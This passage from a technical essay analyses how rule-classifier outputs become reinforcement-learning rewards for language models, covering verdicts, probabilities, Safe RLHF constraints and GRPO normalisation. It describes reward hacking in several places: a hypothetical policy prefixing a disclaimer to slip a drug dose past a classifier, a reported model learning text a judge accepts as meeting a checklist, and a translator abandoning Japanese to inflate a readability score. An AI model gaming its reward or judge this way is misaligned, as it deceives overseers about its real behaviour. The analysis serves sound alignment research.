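| Preference score | 75.9% | 15.1% | 7.68 |
| Preference score, settings tuned to limit length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 7.40 |
| Preference score and rule verdicts | 77.2% | 21.6% | 7.85 |

The largest gain, in the middle column, probably comes more from brevity than from the verdicts. The judge's prompt allowed a 1 only if the reply satisfied the rule and was also concise, so a wordy reply could fail every rule. Two versions without the conciseness requirement scored 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best baseline. (The table with these results appears to have two column headings swapped, so the figures here follow the main results.) The experiment supports adding rules to a preference score, but it gives no evidence that rounding the probabilities to verdicts helps,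 because none of the comparisons used the probabilities themselves.

The evidence on reward hacking is similar. Over two passes through the training data, the win rate of ordinary preference training fell after step 52, while the version with rules and the length-tuned baseline without rules both held up. On prompts from a different benchmark, the version with rules stayed about 5 points ahead of that baseline, although each test used only 128 prompts.

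Wang and Xiong also multiplied the rule reward by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to match the scale of the preference score. The subtraction has no effect because the baseline cancels it. They sampled two replies per prompt, and GRPO's rescaling gives every untied pair the same two advantages, one positive and one negative. The factor of 10 therefore mattered mainly when the rules and the preference score favoured different replies.

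To check the judge's consistency, the researchers sampled its verdict 100 times on each of a few dozen replies. The more common answer came up about 83% of the time, which they take as a sign of reliability, though about one verdict in six went the other way. In training they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it always returned the more likely answer. This removes the random variation, but the judge then repeats any wrong verdict whenever the same reply appears, and the policy can learn to rely on that error.

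OpenAI had used verdicts earlier, in the classifiers described in its 2023 report on GPT-4. These classifiers, themselves GPT-4 models, took a reply and a rubric written by people and assigned the reply to one of several classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, a reply with disallowed content, or a safe reply that did not refuse. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The Rule-Based Rewards that OpenAI described in 2024 extended this approach by using probabilities for narrower propositions.

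### Rubric judges at current laboratories

Laboratories use rubrics to judge replies, but their reports often leave out how a judgement becomes a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples and calls such practices "often only partially documented".

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, says that DeepSeek stopped using ordinary scalar reward models for tasks that a simple program can't check. Instead, a generative reward model evaluates replies to those tasks using rubrics. The policy itself acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. The report describes the judge without giving a formula for turning its evaluations into numbers. Since the judge is also the model in training, its error rates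 may change from one update to the next.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, relies more on comparisons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 compares its own replies in pairs under a rubric, while the judge for Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons. (For attempts to trick Kimi K2 into unsafe behaviour, a judge instead gave a verdict of success or failure.) Comparisons don't require a threshold, but they can't show that every candidate is bad. If all eight replies to the question about the swollen knee name a drug and a dose, one still wins the tournament. The paper adds that neither company reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

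### What errors do to a verdict

Suppose a reply earns 1 if the classifier says it complies and 0 otherwise. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate, the share of compliant replies that the classifier wrongly fails, and *m* the miss rate, the share of violating replies that it wrongly passes. A compliant reply then earns 1 − *a* on average and a violating reply earns *m*. The gap between them is

$$(1 - a) - m = 1 - a - m$$

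With *a* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, compliant replies earn 0.9 and violations 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. More generally, if *c* is 1 for a reply that really complies and 0 for one that doesn't,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verdict} \mid c] = m + (1 - a - m)\,c$$

The constant *m* is the same for every reply, so subtracting the baseline removes it. On average, each update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect classifier, but is 0.7 times as large. If *a* and *m* add to 1, the verdicts provide no training signal, and if they add to more than 1, training favours violations.

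When about half the replies comply, the errors barely change the overall variance of the reward, so the smaller gap means training needs roughly twice as many replies (1/0.7²) to get an equally clear signal. The smaller gap also means a KL penalty limits the policy more. At Sparrow's KL weight of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of compliance by 33 instead of 148.

Turning *p* into a verdict requires a threshold above which a reply counts as a violation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The best threshold for this purpose makes 1 − *a* − *m* as large as possible, and it need not be 0.5. The squeezed classifier from the earlier example gave 0.6 to violations and 0.5 to other replies, so a threshold of 0.55 separates the two perfectly. Judges can differ a lot in strictness even when they rank models alike. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges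 put eleven models in nearly the same order, but one gave the untrained model 54.1 and the other gave the same replies 33.7.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used mathematics problems, where an answer key shows which verdicts are wrong, to measure the effect of errors. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with several rewards and tested it on 500 problems. Both judges were based on the same 27-billion-parameter model.

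| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% |
| Judge, ordinary token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Judge with a trained readout | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

A coin flip has *a* = *m* = 0.5, so its gap is zero, and its small gain was within the noise. This control is useful because Qwen models have sometimes improved at mathematics even with random rewards. The judge with the trained readout did as well as the answer key, although it made mistakes and never saw the correct answers.

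The judge did less well in a separate 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. At a threshold of 0.5, it passed only 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones. A verdict with these error rates would have a gap of about 0.55 between the two pass rates. The policy reached 74.1% on the test, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. With one run each, this difference is too small to be conclusive.

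The reward in that run combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error, so it was not a verdict. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of only 0.32. A verdict from the same judge would have separated right from wrong more clearly, but would have treated nearly all the wrong answers alike. Distinguishing between wrong answers matters on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor added the partial credit to the answer key's reward rather than to the judge's probability, 42% to 51% of the groups of eight answers contained no correct one. The answer key alone would have given every answer in those groups a reward of 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

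Ties may be useful for rules that the policy already obeys. If 1% of replies break a rule, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and accurate verdicts give every reply in those groups a 1. The policy learns nothing about the rule from those groups, but it also isn't rewarded for meaningless differences between harmless replies. Whitening the probabilities can magnify those differences.

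### Errors that the policy can find

The formula for the gap assumes that the classifier's mistakes don't depend on anything the policy can change. Suppose eight in ten violations of the medical rule name a dose outright, and the classifier always catches them. The other two in ten begin with "I'm not a doctor, but" and then name the same dose, and the classifier always misses them. Compliant replies still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

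| Reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.9 |
| Names a dose outright | 0 |
| Names a dose after the disclaimer | 1 |

The average miss rate is 0.2 and the average gap is 0.7, as before. But a response that gives the disclaimer and then the dose now earns the highest reward. The policy first learns to stop naming doses outright, which looks like progress. Then it learns to add the disclaimer, and the miss rate rises from 0.2 towards 1. A developer who measured the error rates only at the start would have expected training to succeed.

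*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides evidence of both kinds of error. Two judges scored its medical model before and after training. The first was from the same family as the judge used in training, and the second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was from a different developer. If we treat the second judge as correct and assume the first makes errors at fixed rates, the formula implies that the first judge's scores should change in the same direction as the second's, but by less.

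This fits the results on the physician-written criteria, where the second judge measured a drop of 28.1 points and the first a drop of 8.2, or 0.29 times as much. The share of these criteria that the first judge passed and the second failed rose from 27.5% to between 44% and 46%. A constant miss rate of about 60% would produce roughly the same rise, because the trained model failed more criteria, so the rise need not mean that the first judge became less accurate.

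The checklist that served as the reward shows the opposite pattern. The gain was 17.7 points under the first judge and 5.5 under the second. Fixed error rates can only shrink a change, so they can't explain this. Training seems to have taught the model to write text that the first judge accepts as meeting the checklist but the second does not. The second judge also makes mistakes, but random errors would be unlikely to reverse the pattern between the two sets of criteria.

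Exploitable errors don't always show up so quickly. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge passed stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. The run was short and the policy was small, and a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem may be harder to disguise than bad medical advice.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A multiplier keeps more of the number than a verdict does. OpenAI used one for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Earlier models had learned to judge from a request whether to answer or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details for igniting a firework compound when the question looked technical, but refused when a user asked for the same information with the words "tell me how to". The new reward looks at what the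 reply contains:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant reply gets *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline one gets a value in between.

When the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, the value of extra helpfulness depends on how safe the reply is. To compare this with a sum, we can use *q* as the safety score for the four replies about the swollen knee and invent a helpfulness score for each.

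| Reply | *h* | *q* | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (see a doctor, nothing else) | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| B (explains swelling, then doctor) | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| C (rest and ice help most people) | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| D (names a drug and a dose) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

Raising reply D's helpfulness from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the product. The same increase for reply B would add 0.09 to the product. Multiplying therefore gives the policy almost no extra reward for making a rule-breaking answer more helpful. The product changes gradually with the probability of a violation, whereas the reward in Llama 2 jumps at a safety score of 0.15.

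A product isn't always stricter than a sum, though. The sum puts the bare referral, A, well ahead of the doubtful reply, C, but the product puts C slightly ahead because C is twice as helpful. The product also gives little credit for safety when a reply is useless. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.05 earns at most 0.05, barely more than reply D.

This explains why OpenAI counts two kinds of helpfulness. A reply can score well on *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. If only the first kind counted, every refusal of a harmful request would have an *h* near zero and get almost no reward, just like a violation, so training would do little to favor refusals.

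Using the classifier's score as a multiplier requires a meaningful scale, because a score of 0.5 halves the value of a reply. If *s* is a calibrated *q*, the product is the reply's expected helpfulness, counting a reply that violates the rules as worthless. OpenAI's *s* can't be interpreted this simply because it combines how serious a violation is with how definite it is, so a minor violation and a 50% chance of a major one might get the same score.

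When *q* multiplies the reward, training can favour a violation even if the classifier ranks every violation below every compliant reply. The squeezed classifier would give a compliant reply a *q* of 0.5 and a violation 0.4. Reply A would then earn 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and reply D 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so training would favour giving the dose.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the product was safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones, and more helpful overall. However, the other model had refusal training, and the new method also changed the supervised examples that came before reinforcement learning. The results therefore support the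 approach as a whole, but they don't show that a product works better than a sum.

### A limit on average violations

A constraint lets the developer set an acceptable level of violations instead of choosing how heavily to penalise each one. The best-known example is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists it among the main variants of learning from human feedback. Safe RLHF trains two models on separate human judgements, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then trains the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit *d*.

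The algorithm turns this into an ordinary reward by subtracting the cost times a penalty weight λ, which changes during training:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, C \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

Here *C* is the cost of a reply, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of recent replies, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. This update is a simplified version of the one Dai and colleagues use, which adjusts the logarithm of λ to keep λ positive.

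With a rule classifier, the cost can be *p*. Suppose the limit is 0.05, λ starts at 1 and η is 2.

1. The first batch of replies has an average *p* of 0.20. The weight becomes 1 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.30.
2. The policy becomes more careful, and the second batch has an average *p* of 0.02. The weight becomes 1.30 + 2 × (0.02 − 0.05) = 1.24.

The difference in *p* between replies A and D is 0.93, so D's extra penalty rises from 0.93 to 1.21 after the first update and then falls to 1.15. If the policy stays below the limit, λ keeps falling until it reaches zero or violations become worthwhile again. The policy will therefore tend to let violations rise to the limit whenever breaking the rule makes replies more helpful. The approach is still in use, for example in Safe RLHF-V (2025), which applies it to models that also take images as input.

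A constraint works only if the classifier's average is correct. If the classifier underestimates violations by half, a measured average of 0.05 means that the policy breaks the rule 10% of the time. The squeezed classifier can instead overestimate violations, because it never gives a *p* below 0.5. No policy could bring its average down to 0.05, so λ would rise without end even if the policy never broke the rule.

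Verdicts can cause the same problem. If a policy breaks a rule at a rate *v*, the classifier reports an average violation rate of

$$a + (1 - a - m)\,v$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a perfectly obedient policy still appears to break the rule 10% of the time. Under a 5% limit, the penalty would keep increasing and push the policy towards refusing harmless requests. A developer who knows that the false-alarm rate *a* is 0.1 and the miss rate *m* is 0.2 can correct for this by setting the limit at 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same.

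Even when the classifier's average is correct, a policy can satisfy the constraint while often breaking a rule on one kind of prompt. If one prompt in ten asks for medical advice and the policy breaks the medical rule on half of those prompts, the overall violation rate is 5% and the constraint is satisfied. A separate limit for medical prompts, with its own penalty weight, would prevent this, but the classifier's average would then have to be correct for those prompts in particular.

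## How normalisation changes the penalty that reaches the model

Before updating the policy, the training algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward converted from the classifier's output, and often divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Two conversions that look very different can therefore produce nearly the same update.

### The four replies under four conversions

Suppose the policy samples the four replies about the swollen knee as one group, and the baseline is the group's average reward. Each cell below gives the reward, then the advantage. The verdict is 1 if *q* is above 0.5, so reply C narrowly fails.

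| Reply | *q* | log *q* | Log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (see a doctor, nothing else) | 0.98 → +0.37 | −0.02 → +0.93 | 3.89 → +3.11 | 1 → +0.5 |
| B (explains swelling, then doctor) | 0.90 → +0.29 | −0.11 → +0.85 | 2.20 → +1.41 | 1 → +0.5 |
| C (rest and ice help most people) | 0.50 → −0.11 | −0.69 → +0.26 | 0 → −0.79 | 0 → −0.5 |
| D (names a drug and a dose) | 0.05 → −0.56 | −3.00 → −2.04 | −2.94 → −3.73 | 0 → −0.5 |

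All four conversions encourage A and B and discourage D. The results differ for C, which has a compliance probability of 0.5. *q* discourages it and log *q* encourages it. Each conversion has a different break-even point for the group. With *q*, it is the mean of the compliance probabilities, 0.61. With log *q*, it is their geometric mean, which D lowers to 0.39, so C is above it. With the log-odds, it is 0.69.

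Training on log *q* encourages replies like C only while the policy still produces replies like D. In a group of only A, B and C, log *q* gives C an advantage of −0.42. A policy trained on log *q* would therefore tend to drop the flagrant violations first and the doubtful replies later, while one trained on *q* would start dropping both at once.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, adds a second step. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

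$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of replies sampled for the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that leaves out both this division and a separate division by reply length. The first table therefore shows the values Dr. GRPO would use, and the next one those for GRPO.

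| Reply | *q* | log *q* | Log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.01 | +0.77 | +1.21 | +1 |
| B | +0.79 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +1 |
| C | −0.29 | +0.22 | −0.31 | −1 |
| D | −1.51 | −1.69 | −1.46 | −1 |

The division doesn't change any sign or the order of the replies within a column, but it removes most of the difference in scale. Before the division, the penalty for D was 3.7 times as large under log *q* as under *q*. Afterwards, it is only 12% larger. The log-odds gave the harshest penalty before the division and now give a slightly milder one than *q*.

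When a group contains only two distinct scores, the choice of conversion makes no difference. If seven replies have a *q* of 0.98 and one has 0.05, GRPO gives the seven +0.38 and the violation −2.65 under all four conversions. It would give the same advantages if the violation had a *q* of 0.0001. In such a group, the logarithm therefore loses its main attraction, which is a much heavier penalty for a near-certain violation.

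This also limits the harm from a single misjudged reply. No advantage can exceed the square root of *G* − 1 in size, or 2.65 for eight replies. But an extreme reward still distorts the rest of its group. If we replace D with a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.0001, A, B and C get advantages of 0.64, 0.62 and 0.47 with log *q*, so the policy learns almost nothing about the difference between them. With *q*, they get 0.99, 0.79 and −0.24.

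GRPO's normalisation also weakens the Bayesian argument for log *q*. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so dividing the reward by a standard deviation has roughly the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight γ by that standard deviation. Each prompt then has its own effective γ, which changes as the policy changes, and the best policy is no longer the starting policy conditioned on compliance. A developer who chose log *q* for its Bayesian justification should use Dr. GRPO or divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

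For verdicts, the effect of the division has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if *k* of *G* replies pass, the GRPO update for the prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for passing and failing replies. Dr. GRPO has σ² in place of σ. With eight replies, σ is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for a single violation. A group with one violation therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

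Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight on lopsided groups a "question-level difficulty bias". It may well be unwanted for a mathematics problem, but a developer might welcome it for a safety rule that the policy has nearly stopped breaking. The effect is small with verdicts, because the multiplier 1/σ can vary only between 2.00 and 3.02 in mixed groups of eight. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports averages of 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones across five GRPO runs.

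### Groups in which every reply complies

With graded rewards, the multiplier has no such limit. Suppose all four replies to a prompt obey the rule, and the classifier gives them violation probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The standard deviation is 0.0011, so GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The last reply gets nearly the same penalty as reply D, which named a drug and a dose, even though the classifier gives the last reply a 99.6% probability of complying.

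Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because log *q* is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, so the advantages come out the same. Verdicts avoid the problem because all four replies get the same verdict. Dr. GRPO avoids it for *q* and log *q*, whose advantages stay within 0.0015 of zero, but not for the log-odds. These range from 6.9 to 5.5 in this group and give advantages from +0.80 to −0.59 even without division.

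Differences this small may be just classifier error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the judge's error as random noise and calculates how often it reverses the sign of an advantage. For a reply whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the mean of a group of eight, the sign is wrong about 14% of the time if the noise is as large as the true spread, and 36% of the time if it is three times as large. The division doesn't cause these reversals, but it gives each one as much weight as a real violation.

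*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also tested its general argument about noisy and tightly clustered rewards. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a preference reward model's scores, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6% and the creative-writing score on another from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference with error-free right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports an average gain of 0.06 from removing it when training a model to state its confidence accurately.

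Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found more mixed results. They trained models to recommend films and books, and one of their rewards was the share of human responders who had named the same title. If 40 people responded and a group's only hit is a title that one of them named, GRPO gives that hit the same advantage as a title all 40 had named. The researchers describe this calculation as a worst case. One run with this reward collapsed after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and controls on length, trained normally and did as well as one with 0-or-1 rewards. In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation.

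An easy safeguard is to increase the constant that implementations already add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is usually tiny. With the 0.0001 that Li, Jiang and colleagues used, the largest advantage in the all-compliant group falls only from 1.34 to 1.23. A constant of 0.05 would reduce that advantage to 0.03, but would reduce reply D's penalty only from 1.51 to 1.33.

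### Normalising before or after adding

Rule scores rarely make up the whole reward. When a developer combines them with a preference score, the algorithm can add the rewards and then normalise the total, as ordinary GRPO does, or normalise each reward before adding them. The two methods can give results with different signs for the same reply. The next table puts the invented helpfulness scores for the four replies on a ten-point scale and combines them with *q*.

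| Reply | Preference score | *q* | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.98 | −1.52 | −0.49 |
| B | 7 | 0.90 | +0.55 | +1.14 |
| C | 6 | 0.50 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| D | 9 | 0.05 | +1.16 | −0.24 |

Adding the two rewards before normalising makes training encourage D most, because the preference scores vary about six times as much as *q*, so *q* has little effect on the sum. Normalising each reward before adding gives them equal influence, so training encourages B most and discourages D, though less than it discourages the unhelpful referral.

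Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage under ordinary GRPO is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

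They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. A separate judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. Dr. GRPO reached 42.6%, and normalising first reached 68.8%. Dr. GRPO can't correct the imbalance because it leaves the rewards on their original scales.

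In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues make a related point about lost information. Suppose a prompt has two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one reply passes neither test and the other passes one, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages as it would if the second reply had passed both. Normalising first makes the second case count twice as much. (They also say that it would separate three replies that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights it would not, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.)

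In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalised first | 32.8% | 80.7% |

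The 0% result is a reason not to treat Dr. GRPO as a general fix. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When replies tie on correctness, GRPO's division enlarges the remaining difference in format. Without the division, that difference may have been too small to learn from. This is a guess, and Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training.

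These experiments used two or three rewards that the policy was still learning to satisfy. A list of 23 rules is different, because a typical group of replies obeys nearly all of them. Suppose one of eight replies breaks the medical rule, and the other 22 rules show only tiny random differences in *q*. Normalising every rule first gives the violation −2.65 on the medical rule, but the other 22 rules each add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 4.7, so the violating reply would get a positive total more than a quarter of the time. (Sparrow also rescaled each rule before averaging, but it used a running standard deviation over many prompts, so one uniform group couldn't shrink the divisor.)

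If the developer adds the 23 probabilities before normalising, the noise stays tiny and the violation stands out. It is therefore sensible to combine the rules into one score, then normalise that score and the preference score separately. Normalising each rule first is much safer with verdicts than with probabilities, because a rule that all eight replies pass contributes nothing.

### Graded and binary rewards in training

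By the arithmetic, verdicts work better in some groups and probabilities in others, so the choice depends on which groups occur in practice. The closest direct test is in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, whose judge compares each answer with a reference answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, using either the judge's verdict or the probability behind it as the reward. They repeated the comparison with three training algorithms and two judges. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 college-level questions from many subjects, where the untrained model scored 15.0%.

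| Algorithm | Judge | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |

The probability did better than the verdict in four of the six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. On school mathematics, the two rewards were within a point of each other, and the verdict did slightly better in five of six comparisons. The researchers suggest that the judge's probabilities for mathematics answers are almost always close to 0 or 1, so they add little to the verdict, while its probabilities on the broader questions more often fall in between.

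The algorithm mattered about as much as the reward. With REINFORCE++, the advantage of using the probability as the reward disappeared or reversed. All the runs also normalised rewards over a whole batch, so they avoided dividing by the tiny spread of a group with nearly identical rewards. Judging an answer against a reference is also easier than deciding whether recommending rest and ice counts as medical advice.

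*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared True-or-False verdicts with written ratings from 0 to 10, using GRPO on medical, scientific and research questions. The ratings led to better test scores in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. These included seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but only three of the other eight. Ratings reduced ties between replies in every setting, so the uneven results suggest that breaking ties helps only when the judge can tell the replies apart.

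Pass-or-fail verdicts clearly do not work as rewards when almost no answers pass. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a strict pass-or-fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 answers, and gave zero to an answer that earned 92% of the available rubric score. Graded versions gave some credit to 62% of answers. This problem is rare with safety rules because most replies pass.

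Some comparisons change more than the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares a graded rubric reward with a pass-or-fail control, but only the graded runs replaced groups whose replies had all tied. The researchers left this replacement out of the control to show how ties stall training. But a developer who uses pass-or-fail verdicts could easily add it, so the comparison understates how well verdicts can work.

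The closest evidence on *q* versus log *q* comes from *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the reward is the probability that the policy itself gives to a reference answer, or the logarithm of that probability. The experiments used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide, so it preserved the shape of the conversion. Training on the plain probability made little distinction between giving the correct answer a 1% chance and giving it none, while models trained on the logarithm kept some probability on every plausible answer. The conversion can therefore change what a model learns when the algorithm preserves it. But this reward depends on the policy's own parameters, unlike the output of a frozen rule classifier.

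### The missing experiment

A decisive test would use one frozen rule classifier, one starting policy and one set of prompts, and change only the conversion. Researchers would train separate policies on *q*, clipped log *q*, clipped log-odds and verdicts, each with and without GRPO's division, and repeat every run with several random seeds. Human raters, or a classifier not used in training, would then count violations and needless refusals.

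The comparison should use policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, as Wang and colleagues did when testing the log-sigmoid. In the running example, the log-odds vary seven times as much as *q*, so without the division, using the same γ for both would mostly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with the Dr. GRPO loss so that their judge's probability would enter the update "on its own scale", but they did not try other conversions of that probability.

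The prompts would need to produce many borderline replies like C. If every group held only clear violations and equally clear successes, the runs with the division would give the same results whichever conversion the developer had chosen.

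## Whether the probabilities must be calibrated or only rank replies correctly

The advantages calculated for the four swollen-knee replies assumed that the classifier's probabilities were accurate. Reply C, which says that rest and ice help most people, had a compliance probability of 0.5. If its true chance of complying is 0.2 or 0.8, some but not all conversions to reward push the policy in the wrong direction, even when the classifier ranks all four replies correctly.

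*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick good replies only has to rank them correctly. Its scores can differ from the true reward by any monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that preserves the order. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) say that correct ranking is also enough for methods that generate several candidates and keep the best. They think calibration is essential for other purposes, such as deciding when a model should say "I don't know" or how much computation to use on a problem.

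Both arguments are about selecting replies. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the rewards, because it encourages a reply only if its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the group's average. If three replies have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.47, so training discourages the middle reply. If the middle reward were 0.6, the average would be 0.53 and training would encourage that reply, although the order hasn't changed. When no rewards tie, the order guarantees only that training encourages the reply with the highest reward and discourages the one with the lowest.

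Training can also be very slow even when the reward model ranks replies correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives a policy's replies nearly equal rewards, the training objective is almost flat, however accurate the reward model is. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, policies sometimes improved faster with less accurate reward models because those models' rewards varied more. Calibration doesn't fix this, as the earlier base-rate classifier example showed.

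The argument for calibration is that rewards need to be comparable across prompts and rules. All prompts share one set of parameters, so a prompt with larger advantages has more influence on each update. If a violation probability of 0.3 means something different for medical advice than for threats, the sum of the two probabilities has no clear meaning.

### Stretching and shifting the log-odds

A simple model of miscalibration shows which conversions are vulnerable. Let *z* be a reply's true log-odds of compliance, and suppose the classifier reports

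$$z' = a z + b, \qquad a > 0$$

A stretch *a* above 1 makes the classifier overconfident. A positive shift *b* makes it lenient and a negative one makes it strict. The order of the replies is always correct.

With log-odds as the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(az+b)/\gamma} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{z/(\gamma/a)}$$

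The shift has no effect because it multiplies the unnormalized probability of every reply to the prompt by the same factor. The stretch only changes the effective KL weight from γ to γ/*a*, so if a developer sets γ to 0.2 and the classifier has *a* = 2, the effective weight is 0.1. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also removes the stretch from the advantages.

The plain probability becomes

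$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{a}}$$

and no choice of γ can undo that in general, because the curve itself has bent. The logarithm behaves differently at its two ends. For near-certain violations, log *q′* is close to *az* + *b*, so the shift nearly cancels. For replies that almost certainly comply, log *q′* is close to −*p′*, and with *a* = 1 a shift of −2 multiplies these small penalties by *e*², or about 7.4.

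With a verdict threshold of 0.5, a reply passes when *az* + *b* is positive, so the real cut-off is a compliance probability of σ(−*b*/*a*), where σ is the sigmoid function. If *a* = 1, a reply needs more than a 12% chance of complying to pass when *b* = 2, and more than 88% when *b* = −2. A stretch without a shift (*b* = 0) leaves the cut-off at 50%.

The table gives reply C's advantage in the group of four, with *a* = 1 and no division by the standard deviation.

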